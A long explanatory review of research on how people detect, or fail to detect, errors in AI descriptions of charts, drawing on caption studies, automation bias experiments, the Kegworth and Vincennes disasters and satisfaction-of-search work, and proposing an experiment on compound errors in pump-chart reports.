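The engineering students' only task was to say whether each answer was right, so they had to consider every one. The statistics learners were trying to solve practice problems. They could earn a bonus by reporting an error, but they could also carry on without considering whether the last reply was true.

The way researchers handle their data can create the same difference. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, some participants had supporting information to help them judge the answers. The researchers excluded an article if a participant had opened this information for fewer than four of its five answers, and they replaced participants who lost two or more articles. This suits a study of how well the information works for people who use it, but it removes people who don't check, and nearly everyone in Lee and colleagues' study seems not to have checked.

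A detection rate can be very low even if people are good at spotting errors when they look. Suppose operators catch 92% of false reports when they compare the report with its chart, and none when they don't. If they compare one report in six, they catch about 15% overall (92% × 1/6). The one-in-six figure was chosen to produce that answer, and the two real studies also differed in subject, in participants and in how people registered an error.

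Like the statistics learners, an operator who reads the AI's reports on the pumps is not asked for a verdict on each one, but like the engineering students, the operator knows how to read the chart. Checking a report against the chart is also quicker than opening a textbook or working through a physics problem. That should help operators notice misreadings, but only if they check, and none of these studies measured how often people look from a report to the chart beside it.

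### Checking without seeing the image

Blind people who use AI to describe images can't make that comparison. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 people about visual assistance apps such as Seeing AI and Be My Eyes, which use a phone's camera to read text, identify products or describe a scene. All but one were totally blind, some with light perception, and all used such apps at least weekly. They described errors involving complicated page layouts, languages other than English and objects from some cultures.

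The participants had four main ways of checking:

- They tried an app on familiar things, or where a mistake would do little harm, to learn how far to trust it.
- They used touch and other senses.
- They asked sighted people, and chose carefully when to do so.
- They compared the results from different apps or devices.

Trying an app on something familiar improves a person's mental model of the system, but it doesn't check the next description. An app that correctly identifies a known tin of soup can still misread an unfamiliar label. The other methods provide more evidence about the item itself, and their value depends on how independent that evidence is. Touch isn't affected by the camera's faults, but two apps may make the same mistake if they run on the same AI model or get the same blurred photograph. Their agreement is then no better evidence than the agreement between the displays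 and the paper chart on the Royal Majesty.

How much people check also depends on the consequences an error would have for them. Alharbi and colleagues cite earlier research in which blind people tolerated low-risk errors from navigation aids but not ones that could embarrass them, such as a mislabelled bathroom sign. Participants in their own study disagreed about whether apps should display confidence ratings. Some thought ratings would let them discard doubtful results quickly, and others felt the extra information would interrupt what they were doing.

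Interviews can't provide a detection rate, because people can describe only the errors they eventually noticed. Someone who missed a hundred wrong descriptions and caught two can report only two. The same is true of sighted users who say they have rarely seen an AI system misread a chart. A researcher can count the errors users missed only by knowing which descriptions were false.

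## Why do people miss a mismatch between a chart and its description?

People overlook conflicts between a chart and its text even when no AI is involved. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers wrote the titles and captions themselves, because trust or distrust of a machine can't affect the results.

### Titles that point the other way

Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2018), in *Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics*, used a chart of the US defence budget over 50 years. One line showed the budget in constant dollars, which had risen unevenly, and the other showed it as a share of the economy, which had fallen. A title could truthfully describe either line. Viewers who saw different titles took opposite messages from the chart, and most of them thought the chart was neutral.

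Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2019) made the conflict sharper in a follow-up, *Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment*. For 100 participants, the title described one line, drawn in pale grey dots, while the chart emphasised the other. Another 100 saw a chart without the title's line, so a title about a shrinking budget could appear above a single rising line. The researchers added this second version because most people in a pilot study hadn't noticed the conflict in the first version.

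Participants answered two or three factual questions about each chart, such as how high the budget went during the Vietnam War. They then wrote down the chart's main message from memory. In both versions, what they wrote matched the title more often than the chart. When the line was missing, more people called the information biased, and they found the data, chart and title less credible. Most still called it neutral, reasoning that statistics can't be biased.

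The factual questions gave participants a reason to read the chart closely, so a failure to look at it probably isn't the whole explanation. But the titles weren't false. A budget can rise in dollars and fall as a share of the economy, so a reader who spotted the switch had no error to report. "Pump A rose" beside a falling line is different because the two can't both be right. The experiment shows that titles influence what people remember, but not how often people detect false titles. *Effects of title wording on memory of trends in line graphs* found that stronger wording changed how people remembered a trend in some conditions but not in every experiment.

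### Captions about minor features

Suppose a chart of US mortgage rates from 1970 to 2018 has a tall peak in 1981, but its caption mentions only a slight rise between 1997 and 1999. The caption is true, but few readers would have noticed that rise on their own. Kim, Setlur and Agrawala (2021), in *Towards Understanding How Readers Integrate Charts and Captions*, tested what people remember from charts paired with captions. They first had 219 people mark the most prominent features of 43 line charts. Another 2,168 people then each saw one chart, usually with a caption, and listed their takeaways from memory.

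When the caption described something that hardly stood out, readers were more likely to report the chart's most prominent feature than the one in the caption. When the caption described the second or third most prominent feature, readers reported that feature at least as often as the most prominent one. They rated their reliance on the chart at about 4.6 out of 5 and on the caption at about 2.7.

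Readers were also more likely to report the feature a caption described when the caption added outside information, such as "due to runaway inflation". If the same is true of false statements, an AI report that pump A's reading rose "because the valve reopened" may be more convincing than one that only mentions the rise, even though the chart supports neither claim.

Readers mostly followed the text in Kong and colleagues' experiments, but here they often followed the chart. One likely reason is that a single line with a tall peak has an obvious message, while readers of a chart with several lines rely more on the text. Zhu, Cheng and Wu found some support for this in *How Do Captions Affect Visualization Reading?* (2022), a study with 101 people and four charts. Captions made no significant difference to how often people recalled the most prominent feature of charts with one line, but they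 increased recall of both the most prominent feature and the second most prominent on charts with several lines. Readers with a caption were also significantly less likely to mention anything else on those charts.

Because of that last effect, an operator with a dozen pumps on one chart who reads a report about pump A may be less likely to remember what pump F was doing, even if the report is accurate. As in Kong and colleagues' work, though, the captions in these two studies were accurate, and neither study measured whether readers noticed a conflict between caption and chart.

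### News stories with planted errors

Zheng and Ma (2022), in *Evaluating the Effect of Enhanced Text-Visualization Integration on Combating Misinformation*, did measure this. Their 222 participants, recruited through an online work platform, each read three short stories with charts. Each story contained one planted problem:

| Story | Chart | Planted problem |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in Brazil | Line chart | A sentence claims that infections are falling, while the line rises |
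| Obesity as a cause of death | Bar chart | A cut-off axis makes obesity look much less serious than smoking |
| Carbon emissions per person | Bar chart | An upside-down axis makes China look highest when it is lowest |

The Brazil story is closest to an AI system misreading a chart. In the other two, the text matches how the bars look but conflicts with the numbers.

Participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on each story, and the instructions didn't mention errors. After the third story, the researchers asked whether they had found any misinformation and, if so, in which sentence. They then explained the planted problems and asked people who had missed them why they had. Depending on the story and its layout, between 62% and 86% of participants missed the problem. The rest had identified the sentence or shown some reasonable suspicion.

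These figures include people who saw the conflict but didn't treat it as an error. One participant noticed the mismatch but "assumed the text was correct and the chart had been printed wrong". Another thought the text about Brazil referred to the reaction in early January to a spike in December. Some people may also have noticed a problem while reading but forgotten it by the time they were asked, which was after all three stories.

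The study compared three layouts, with 74 people in each. The plain version put the text and chart side by side. The annotated version put the relevant text in boxes on the chart, with arrows to the data. In the linked version, pointing at a sentence highlighted the part of the chart it referred to.

Most people missed the mismatch in every layout, though linking may have helped a little. Differences in detection across the three layouts were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063), but in a direct comparison, readers caught the mismatch more often with linking than with the plain version (p = 0.033). Annotation made a significant difference only in the Brazil story (p = 0.039). That was one of six comparisons by story and layout, so the result could easily be due to chance. In the obesity story, readers with annotations did worse than those with the plain version.

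Readers also rated the text as less credible with both new layouts. The average rating was 5.14 with the plain layout, 4.89 with linking and 4.77 with annotation, where anything above 4 counted as positive. Zheng and Ma see this as a benefit. But all three stories contained a problem, so the study can't show whether readers became better at telling false text from true or just more suspicious of all of it.

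### Automation bias

People could be more likely to miss a mismatch when an AI wrote the description, if they tend to defer to machines. This tendency, called automation bias, leads to two kinds of error. An operator makes an error of omission if they read a report about pump A and so fail to notice that pump B's line has started to fall too. They make an error of commission if they accept the report's claim that "Pump A rose" even though they can see its line falling.

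The grounding of the Royal Majesty involved errors of omission, because the officers missed a change that no loud alarm had announced. Experimental evidence shows the same kind of error, with people detecting fewer engine failures when automation took over the monitoring. The clearest case of commission so far is the statistics chatbot, whose errors were associated with much lower practice scores. Neither kind of error necessarily comes from trust in machines. There was no machine to trust in Zhu and colleagues' study, yet captions also reduced what people recalled about the rest of the chart.

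Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, studied both kinds of wrong advice in one task. Their 58 participants were volunteers on a citizen-science site where people watch short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or stalled. A simulated assistant recommended an answer for each video and was right 75% of the time. Nine in ten of its errors were missed stalls for one group and false alarms for another. The third group got equal numbers of each.

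Participants accepted more of the wrong advice when the assistant mostly missed stalls. That looks like a stronger tendency towards errors of omission, but these volunteers were also worse at spotting stalls without any help. Their unaided results allow a rough estimate of how often they would have been wrong anyway:

| Assistant's usual error | Wrong advice accepted | Errors expected without the assistant |
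|---|---|---|
| Missed stalls | 52% | 42% |
| Equal numbers of both | 44% | 34% |
| False alarms | 32% | 25% |

The wrong advice seems to have added roughly 7 to 10 percentage points in each group, and most of the difference between the groups was already there. This estimate relies on rounded figures, and the unaided test used different videos. The assistant also always gave an answer, and one that says nothing about a stall might have a different effect.

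People can also distrust a machine. Inkpen and colleagues cite a study in which doctors received advice on chest X-rays. All the advice came from human experts, but some was labelled as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI, while physicians with less expertise in the task did not. An AI label on a chart description could therefore make some readers more careful and leave others unaffected.

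### Trust that carries over between tasks

Many people now use one AI system for several jobs, so they may form an opinion of how well it reads charts before it has read one for them. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested how far such opinions carry over from one task to another. Their 240 participants did three tasks with one simulated AI assistant, in varying order. The assistant was right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about photographs.

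Each task had ten questions, for 7,200 trials in all. For each question, participants either answered it themselves or let the AI answer, then saw both the correct answer and the AI's. They also rated how likely the AI was to get the next question right.

Participants carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. A rating that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a rating 3 points higher at the start of the next. The estimate was 4.3 points in a simpler analysis that adjusted less for some people being generally more optimistic than others. The AI's actual accuracy in the earlier task had no separate effect once the analysis accounted for participants' beliefs about it.

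Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational standard, which seems too strict. Someone who doesn't know how a system works can reasonably take good performance on one task as weak evidence about another. The danger is that the evidence may be much weaker than it feels. An operator who has come to rate a system at 90% for proofreading, when others would say 50%, would start with a rating of its chart reading about 12 points higher. (The visual task in the experiment used everyday-knowledge questions, so the size of the effect for charts is unknown.)

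First impressions also changed slowly. Suppose an operator thinks a system is right 80% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from nine earlier reports. One more outcome should then change the belief by

(outcome − current belief) / (9 + 1)

where the outcome is 100 for a correct report and 0 for a false one. After a false report, the belief should fall by 80/10 = 8 points, to 72%. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which in this case would leave the operator at 76%. The researchers estimated how firmly participants held their beliefs by asking how a right or wrong answer would change them, so people changed their minds less than their own predictions implied.

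In that case, the correct answer appeared on screen after every question. Most people who use an AI system get no such feedback, and they count each error they miss as a success. If 10% of a system's reports are false and the user catches a quarter of those, the system will seem right 97.5% of the time.

Inkpen and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Participants used the assistant for 40 videos with feedback and then 40 without. It made ten errors in each set, but their average rating of its performance rose from 2.45 out of 5 after the first set to 3.32 after the second. A simple explanation is that participants noticed fewer of its mistakes without feedback, though growing familiarity could also have contributed.

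Asked whether they knew what kind of errors the assistant made, 72% of participants said no or were unsure. In the two groups whose assistant made nearly all its errors in one direction, 21 of the 33 people who answered thought it made equal numbers of errors on flowing and stalled vessels.

### Four ways to miss a mismatch

An operator who accepts the description "Pump A rose" beside a falling line may not have looked at the line, or may have misread it. They may also have seen the conflict and explained it away, or decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. These cases can look the same to an observer, especially the first and last, because the operator doesn't look at the line in either.

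The reasons that Zheng and Ma's participants gave for missing the planted problems offer a rough guide to how common each one is:

| Reason | Share of reasons | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention was elsewhere | 45.9% | Not looking |
| Too much trust in the text | 15.7% | Explaining away, or not looking |
| Misinterpreted the chart | 11.6% | Misreading |
| Lacked background knowledge | 10.2% | None of the four |
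| Overlooked a broken convention, such as an inverted axis | 8.2% | Misreading |
| Misunderstood what the text referred to | 5.5% | Explaining away, or misreading |
| Wasn't looking for misinformation | 2.7% | Possibly not worth checking |

**Not looking** is the explanation with the most support, but in Zheng and Ma's study it usually meant looking at the wrong part of the story. One participant compared the heights of the bars and ignored the numbers on them. Another had stopped concentrating by the end of the paragraph, where the false sentence was. The few recorded checks by novices making charts with ChatGPT are consistent with this explanation, although chat logs don't record where anyone looked. Zheng and Ma's participants also gave their reasons after learning the answer, when "I wasn't paying attention" may have been the easiest thing to write. Eye tracking would be better evidence,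 as the researchers suggest.

**Misreading the chart** leaves a person without a reliable belief to compare with the text. In Inkpen and colleagues' experiment, participants who were right only 51% of the time without help, about the level of guessing, accepted 64% of the assistant's wrong advice. The nine most skilled participants, who were right 88% of the time without help, accepted 20%. A chart's design can also lead a person and an AI system to make the same mistake, in which case the person sees no mismatch. Inverted axes shifted the answers of all ten vision-language models in one of the chart tests above, and misled many of Zheng and Ma's readers.

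**Explaining the conflict away** is what the participant who suspected a misprint did, and users of the database assistant LinkQ made similar excuses for its odd answers. The table can't show how common this is, because people who trust the text may never compare it with the chart. But it doesn't have to be foolish. Suppose a reader thinks the text is wrong 2% of the time and the chart 1%, and expects to misread a chart like this one 10% of the time. If the text and chart seem to conflict, and exactly one of these things has gone wrong, the probabilities are:

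| | After a quick glance | After a careful second look |
|---|---|---|
| The reader misread the chart | 78% | 25% |
| The text is wrong | 14% | 50% |
| The chart is wrong | 7% | 25% |

The second column assumes that careful reading cuts the reader's error rate to 1%. If a reader has only glanced at the chart and it doesn't seem to match the text, the reader has probably misread it. But it's a mistake to stop there, because if the mismatch remains after a careful second look, the text is probably wrong.

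There is only indirect evidence that people miss a mismatch because they **decide that a check isn't worth it**. Biswas and colleagues' participants were more likely to let the AI answer when they thought it was accurate, and less likely when they were confident in themselves. This suggests that they weighed their confidence in the AI against their confidence in themselves, but they had no option to see the AI's answer and then check it. In Inkpen and colleagues' study, ten people said they used the assistant to verify their own judgments or looked again when it disagreed with them, which takes less time than rechecking every answer. A direct test would vary how long a check takes and count how many people make one.

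### When skipping a check makes sense

Checking every report can be a waste of time when errors are rare. A check pays for itself if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

- *p* is the probability that the report is false.
- *d* is the probability that a check would catch the error.
- *L* is the loss if nobody catches it.
- *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose one report in 100 is false, a check takes ten seconds and catches 90% of errors, and an unnoticed error wastes ten minutes. Each check then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.9 × 600 = 5.4 seconds, less than the ten seconds it takes. Over 500 reports, checking everything would take 83 minutes and save 45 minutes. An operator who skips the checks will miss about five false reports but still spend less time overall.

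The answer changes if an error wastes much more time, say five hours, because the same ten-second check then saves an average of 162 seconds. So low error rates justify skipping checks on routine reports, but not on reports that would lead someone to shut down a pump or leave a failing one running.

The calculation also needs a realistic value for *p*, and an estimate based only on the errors people caught will be too low. When people check less, they find fewer errors, which makes it seem safer to check even less. Checking also shows the operator how reliable the system is, a benefit the formula leaves out.

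The errors may also be concentrated on one kind of chart, as in the earlier scatterplot example. If all five false reports here are among 25 on scatterplots, checking a scatterplot report saves 108 seconds on average, while checking any other report saves nothing. An operator can use this only if they know where the system fails, which Inkpen and colleagues' participants couldn't work out.

The person who saves time by skipping a check may not be the one who bears the loss. The watch officers on the Royal Majesty could have compared the two position receivers in very little time, and not doing so put more than 1,500 people on board at risk.

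## What changes when the system also identifies the wrong thing?

A quick check can expose a false report only if it covers a detail that is wrong. On the pump chart, A falls from 6.0 to 4.0 bar while B stays at 5.0. An operator can reject "Pump A ended at 5.0" by glancing at the end of A's line, and "Pump B ended at 4.0" by glancing at the end of B's. "Pump B fell from 6.0 to 5.0" is harder to catch. This is a compound error, because the system attributed A's fall to B and also understated it by half. But B is at 5.0, so an operator who looks up B's latest pressure will find that it matches the report.

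The table shows what happens when an operator checks each part of a report against the line for the pump it names:

| Report | Type of error | End value | Start value | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pump A fell from 6.0 to 5.0" | Misreading | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| "Pump B fell from 6.0 to 4.0" | Identification error | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| "Pump B fell from 6.0 to 5.0" | Compound error | Passes | Fails | Fails |
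| "Pump B rose from 4.0 to 6.0" | Compound error | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A compound error can be easier to catch than a single one. The last report fails every check, while the lone misreading in the first row fails only one. The third report goes unnoticed only if the operator checks just the end value. That is a natural check to make, though, because operators usually need to act on the latest pressure.

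### One error can hide the other

A single slip could produce the match at 5.0, even though it looks like a coincidence. Suppose the chart labels each line at its right-hand end. A system that follows A's line down to the crossing and then continues along B's will finish at 5.0, next to the label "Pump B", and report that pump B fell from 6.0 to 5.0. Both errors come from the crossing, and the end value is right because the system did finish on B's line. The user may not be able to detect the mistake from the report's tone either, because vision-language models can remain highly confident when they misread a degraded chart, according to *Toward a Machine Bertin* (2026).

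Two accidents from the late 1980s show what can happen when a misidentification is combined with a misreading. In both, people rather than machines misread the displays.

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737 flying from London to Belfast crashed near Kegworth, England. *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990) describes how part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine as the aircraft climbed through 28,300 feet. The aircraft shook, and the pilots smelled burning. The commander thought smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin, and he suspected the right engine because of what he knew about the air-conditioning system. When he asked which engine was causing the trouble, the first officer said, "It's the le... It's the right one." The commander told him to throttle it back 19 seconds after the shaking began, while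 the right engine's readings were steady.

The shaking stopped within two seconds of the pilots throttling back the healthy engine. This persuaded them that it was the faulty one, and they went on to shut it down. But the left engine's vibration reading stayed at its maximum, and it was still high about three minutes after the shutdown. Many passengers and three cabin attendants had seen fire or sparks coming from the left engine, but nobody told the pilots. The left engine lost power 2.4 nautical miles from the runway, and 47 of the 126 people on board died.

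The end of the shaking, like B's end value, fitted the pilots' false belief and so could not reveal their mistake, but the vibration reading could have. The pilots clearly misidentified the engine, but it isn't certain that they also misread a particular instrument, because the first officer couldn't remember what he had seen that made him name the right-hand engine. Trimble concluded that they had not taken in the engine readings before they acted.

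### A wrong identity can make a wrong reading plausible

Suppose a maintenance team has warned that pump B's seal may be leaking. The system's report that "Pump B fell from 6.0 to 5.0" then sounds like the expected leak, so the operator has little reason to look at the chart. The same fall in pump A would have been surprising.

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes seem to have accepted a false reading for this kind of reason. The American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus that had left Bandar Abbas a few minutes earlier. All 290 people aboard died, as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that summer. The crew believed the airliner was an F-14 fighter and was descending towards them.

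The official inquiry, Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), links the first belief to a transponder signal. A crew member picked up a code that intelligence reports had associated with Iranian F-14s, although the airliner was not transmitting it. His equipment read signals from an area he had to move by hand, and he had first set it over Bandar Abbas, an airport that was also a military airfield. The signal may therefore have come from a military aircraft on the ground there.

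When the airliner was within about 15 nautical miles, another crew member began to report that it was losing altitude. It was actually climbing, and had passed 13,000 feet when the ship fired. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, noted that the man's screen would have shown the altitude increasing. He thought the most reasonable explanation was *scenario fulfilment*: under stress and certain that a hostile F-14 was approaching, the man may have rejected data that didn't fit. An airliner that had just taken off would not normally descend, but the crew would expect an attacking fighter to.

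The officer who passed the report to the captain didn't check it. Crist wrote that a quick look at the console in front of the officer would have shown the aircraft climbing. The officer later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning colleagues he had found reliable. He was in much the same position as a user who reads an AI's description beside a chart that contradicts it.

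Another explanation for "descending" is a mix-up over track numbers, the labels that the ship's computer gave to aircraft. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the captain asked about track 4474, which had been the airliner's number, and was told that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true, but the computer had by then given the number to a US Navy jet. *The Vicennes incident* examines the same possibility. In the ship's recorded data, the aircraft with that number was doing 448 knots at one point, close to the 445 knots that one operator recalled for the airliner, whose real speed was about 380. If this explanation is right, the crew read the altitude trend correctly but for the wrong aircraft, so there was no misreading and no compound error. Both explanations may be partly right, since several people believed that the airliner was descending and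 it isn't clear that they reached this belief independently. Either way, believing that it was an F-14 made a descent easier to accept.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report of it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, included the error in a public list of the crew's mistakes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, but in his review he doubted that it had determined the captain's decision. The aircraft was still heading for the ship and not answering warnings, and even without the F-14 label the crew would have classed it as "unidentified assumed hostile".

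Crowe also found that the ship's combat system had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate, but he recommended looking into a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large screens. The captain and his senior officers could not see that trend at a glance on the displays they shared.

### Finding one error can end the search

Since the 1960s, radiologists have suspected that finding one abnormality in an image makes them more likely to miss another. They called this *satisfaction of search*. Many psychologists prefer *subsequent search misses*, because the older name assumes that people stop looking once they are satisfied. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) report in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* that such misses can account for up to a third of some kinds of radiological error.

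Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, tested this with a game called "Ghosts in the Forest". Participants searched photographs of forests and jungles for semi-transparent faces, some easy to see and some faint. Each photograph came in three versions, one with an easy face, one with a faint face in a different place and one with both. A faint face was therefore identical whether or not it had company. The table shows how often people found it:

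| Participants | Faint face alone | Faint face with an easy one |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people with no radiology training | 58.3% | 48.1% |
| 18 radiologists | 68.5% | 50.0% |

The effect sizes were 0.49 for the first group and 0.68 for the radiologists. Each is the average drop divided by how much the drop varied from person to person. Researchers usually call a value around 0.5 medium.

Older estimates of the effect are less reliable. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, showed that the usual calculation can produce an effect from nothing. Suppose people find a hard target 65% of the time and an easy one 90% of the time, and finding one has no influence on finding the other. They will find both in 58.5% of images that contain both (0.65 × 0.9). If they find the easy one first in 80% of those cases, they find easy and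 then hard in 46.8% of images. They find only the easy one in another 31.5% (0.9 × 0.35). The usual method looks only at images where people found the easy target first, and gives a rate for the hard target of

46.8 / (46.8 + 31.5) = 60%

That is five points below 65%, even though the easy target did no harm. The method excludes the cases in which people found the hard target first, and the hard target was probably easier than usual to see in those cases.

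When Becker and colleagues corrected for this, the effect disappeared in two of their own experiments, which had 26 and 33 participants. It shrank but remained significant in a third data set, from other researchers. Adamo and colleagues list four calculations of the effect size in the third data set, ranging from 0.93 to 1.63, and Becker's method gives 0.95.

Hollingworth and colleagues applied the same correction. After finding an easy face first, the untrained participants found the faint one 46.2% of the time, compared with the 55.4% expected if the first find had made no difference. For the radiologists, the figures were 47.4% and 66.3%. The effect seems real in this task, though evidently not in every task.

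Researchers also disagree about the cause. When untrained participants in Hollingworth and colleagues' study missed a faint face, they had searched for an average of 12.8 seconds if they had already found an easy one, compared with 16.5 seconds if the faint face was the only one. Those who searched longer after a first find also tended to show a smaller effect (a correlation of −0.32). But stopping early can't explain every miss. In one study of chest X-rays that Adamo and colleagues review, radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed.

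Another theory is that the first target uses up attention or working memory, the short-term store people use during a task. In support of this, some experiments found that people miss fewer second targets if the first one vanishes once they have found it. However, *The Role of Working Memory in Dual-Target Visual Search* (Gorbunova, Kozlov and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments in which an extra memory task had no effect on how well participants found the second target. A third theory is that finding one target primes people to look for similar ones. Adamo and colleagues describe a simulated baggage search in which people missed more second targets when they were unlike the first.

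If that holds for written reports, readers who catch one part of a compound error may miss the other, because a wrong label and a wrong value look nothing alike. But a one-line report, unlike an X-ray, has only a few parts to check, and finding an error in it is a reason to distrust the rest, whereas finding one fracture doesn't make an X-ray less trustworthy.

An operator who finds one error in a report can avoid being misled by the other by discarding the report, but correcting only the first error leaves the second in place. Suppose the operator reads "Pump B fell from 6.0 to 5.0", sees that the falling line belongs to Pump A, and corrects the label. The new statement, "Pump A fell from 6.0 to 5.0", names the right pump but still puts its pressure 1.0 bar too high. The operator may trust this statement more than the original because they have just checked and corrected it.

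### Do two errors give two chances?

If users' chances of catching each error are independent, a report with two errors should be easier to catch than a report with one, because either error can make the reader suspicious. Suppose users catch 50% of misreadings and 40% of identification errors when each occurs alone. When both occur in the same report, users would miss both 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.6) and notice at least one the other 70%.

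The objection fails if one error makes the other harder to catch, or if finding one ends the search. The following figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them:

- Users check the value half the time. A check always exposes a lone misreading, so they catch 50% of them.
- They notice a wrong pump 40% of the time, and half of those who notice it go on searching for other errors. Those who search on check the value half the time, as before.
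- If they haven't noticed the wrong pump, a value check is only 20% effective, because they are comparing the value with the wrong line.

Out of 1,000 users who each read one report with a compound error:

| What the user does | Users |
|---|---|
| Notices the wrong pump and stops | 200 |
| Notices the wrong pump and searches on, but misses the wrong value | 100 |
| Notices both errors | 100 |
| Misses the wrong pump but notices the wrong value | 60 |
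| Notices nothing | 540 |

Users catch the misreading in 160 cases, or 16%:

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16

This 16% is less than a third of the rate for lone misreadings. Yet 46% of users notice something wrong, nearly as many as the 50% who catch a lone misreading. If researchers asked users only whether the report was correct, compound errors would look almost harmless. Even 16% is too high, because it includes the 60 users who found that the value didn't fit pump B but never realised the report was describing pump A.

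The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a value check keeps more than a third of its effectiveness when users haven't noticed the wrong pump, more than half of all users will notice something, and they will suspect compound errors more often than lone misreadings. But for "Pump B fell from 6.0 to 5.0", checking only the end value is completely ineffective.

Suspicion could also make people check harder. If everyone who noticed the wrong pump then checked the value properly, the catch rate for the misreading would rise from 16% to 46%. That is still slightly below the 50% for lone misreadings, but a value check that was 40% effective instead of 20% would raise it to 52%, so the objection could be right.

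Some evidence suggests that people miss or excuse many identification errors. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), participants missed around half of an AI's errors, although most didn't find errors hard to spot. One participant recognised a mistake only when a second, similar object came up. A wrong label may therefore be easier to notice over several reports than in one.

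*Algorithmic Ways of Seeing* (2024) describes how people responded to an AI that labelled objects in artworks. Some thought it understandable that the AI had called a spear a flute, because the two have a similar shape and colour. Someone who similarly excuses an AI for confusing two lines on a chart that look alike has noticed the error but may not become any more suspicious of the numbers. But one participant who noticed a wrong label began to wonder whether the AI could be trusted at all, as the objection predicts.

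### How to test it

A search limited to preprints found no experiments that combined a misreading and an identification error in one AI report. In the closest study, *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people looked for faults with help from an AI that could also highlight where a fault was. In the second experiment, their error rate averaged 41.7% when the AI highlighted the wrong place and 47.0% when it missed the fault. A misplaced highlight resembles an identification error, but the experiment didn't combine it with a false statement about the fault.

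*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) examines whether an AI's false alarms change how people judge its failures to detect someone near the track. It measures how people rate the AI, but not whether they notice its mistakes.

A direct test would need four versions of the report for each chart:

| | Right pump | Wrong pump |
|---|---|---|
| **Right reading** | "Pump A fell from 6.0 to 4.0" | "Pump B fell from 6.0 to 4.0" |
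| **Wrong reading** | "Pump A fell from 6.0 to 5.0" | "Pump B fell from 6.0 to 5.0" |

Each participant would see many charts, each with one version of its report, and different groups would see different versions. As with the three versions of each forest photograph, this prevents an easy chart from making one kind of error look easier to catch. Most reports should be correct, so that participants don't learn to expect an error every time. The correct reports also show how often participants wrongly reject a report.

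Participants should say whether each report is correct and, if not, rewrite it. The rewritten sentence shows which error they found. Someone who wrote "Pump A fell from 6.0 to 5.0" would have noticed that the report named the wrong pump but missed that it gave the wrong value. Someone who wrote "Pump B held at 5.0" would have made the sentence true without mentioning the pump that was losing pressure.

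Two comparisons matter. The first is between how often people correct the misreading when the pump is right and how often they correct it when the pump is wrong. The second is between how often people notice at least one error in a compound report and the rate expected if the two errors were independent, which was 70% in the example. A lower rate would mean that the errors make each other harder to notice, and a higher rate would mean that they make each other easier to notice. Both comparisons should include everyone who saw the compound report. Counting only those who noticed the wrong pump first would repeat the mistake that Becker and colleagues found in the search experiments.

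The three explanations also need separate tests:

- **Hiding:** some compound errors should match the end value of the pump they name, and others, such as "Pump B fell from 6.0 to 4.5", should not. If coincidental matches are the problem, people will do worse only on the first kind.
- **Plausibility:** before seeing the charts, some participants should hear that pump B may be leaking. If they then miss more false reports of a fall in B, the expected identity is making the reading plausible.
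- **Stopping early:** some participants should hear that a report can contain more than one error. If they then correct more of the misreadings after finding a wrong pump, the others were probably stopping too soon.

A small experiment could detect an effect on misreadings as big as the one in the example. If each person judged one report, about 30 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 16%. Detecting the difference between 50% and 46%, the shares who notice anything at all, would take about 2,400 people per version.

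## What helps people catch misreadings?

Operators catch a misreading by comparing part of a report with the chart, so it helps if they can check each part separately. They can't do this with "Pump B fell from 6.0 to 5.0 bar", because the wrong label leads them to check pump B's line, where the 5.0 looks correct.

### Separating the line from its label

Suppose pump A's line is blue, pump B's is orange and the chart runs from 10:00 to 11:00. A correct report could take this form:

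- Line: the blue line, which starts at the upper left
- Label: blue is pump A in the legend
- Values: 6.0 bar at 10:00 and 4.0 bar at 11:00
- Conclusion: pump A lost 2.0 bar

This report describes the line by its appearance before naming it. The operator can find the blue line without trusting the label, and can check the label against the legend without reading any values. If the system makes the same compound error in this format, two of the four checks expose it:

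| Part | System's report | Chart | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Blue, from the upper left | A blue line starts there | Passes |
| Label | Pump B | Pump A | Fails |
| Value at 10:00 | 6.0 bar | 6.0 bar | Passes |
| Value at 11:00 | 5.0 bar | 4.0 bar | Fails |

The operator now compares the end value with the end of the blue line, and the two don't match. If the operator notices and corrects only the wrong label, the value is still 5.0 while the line ends at 4.0.

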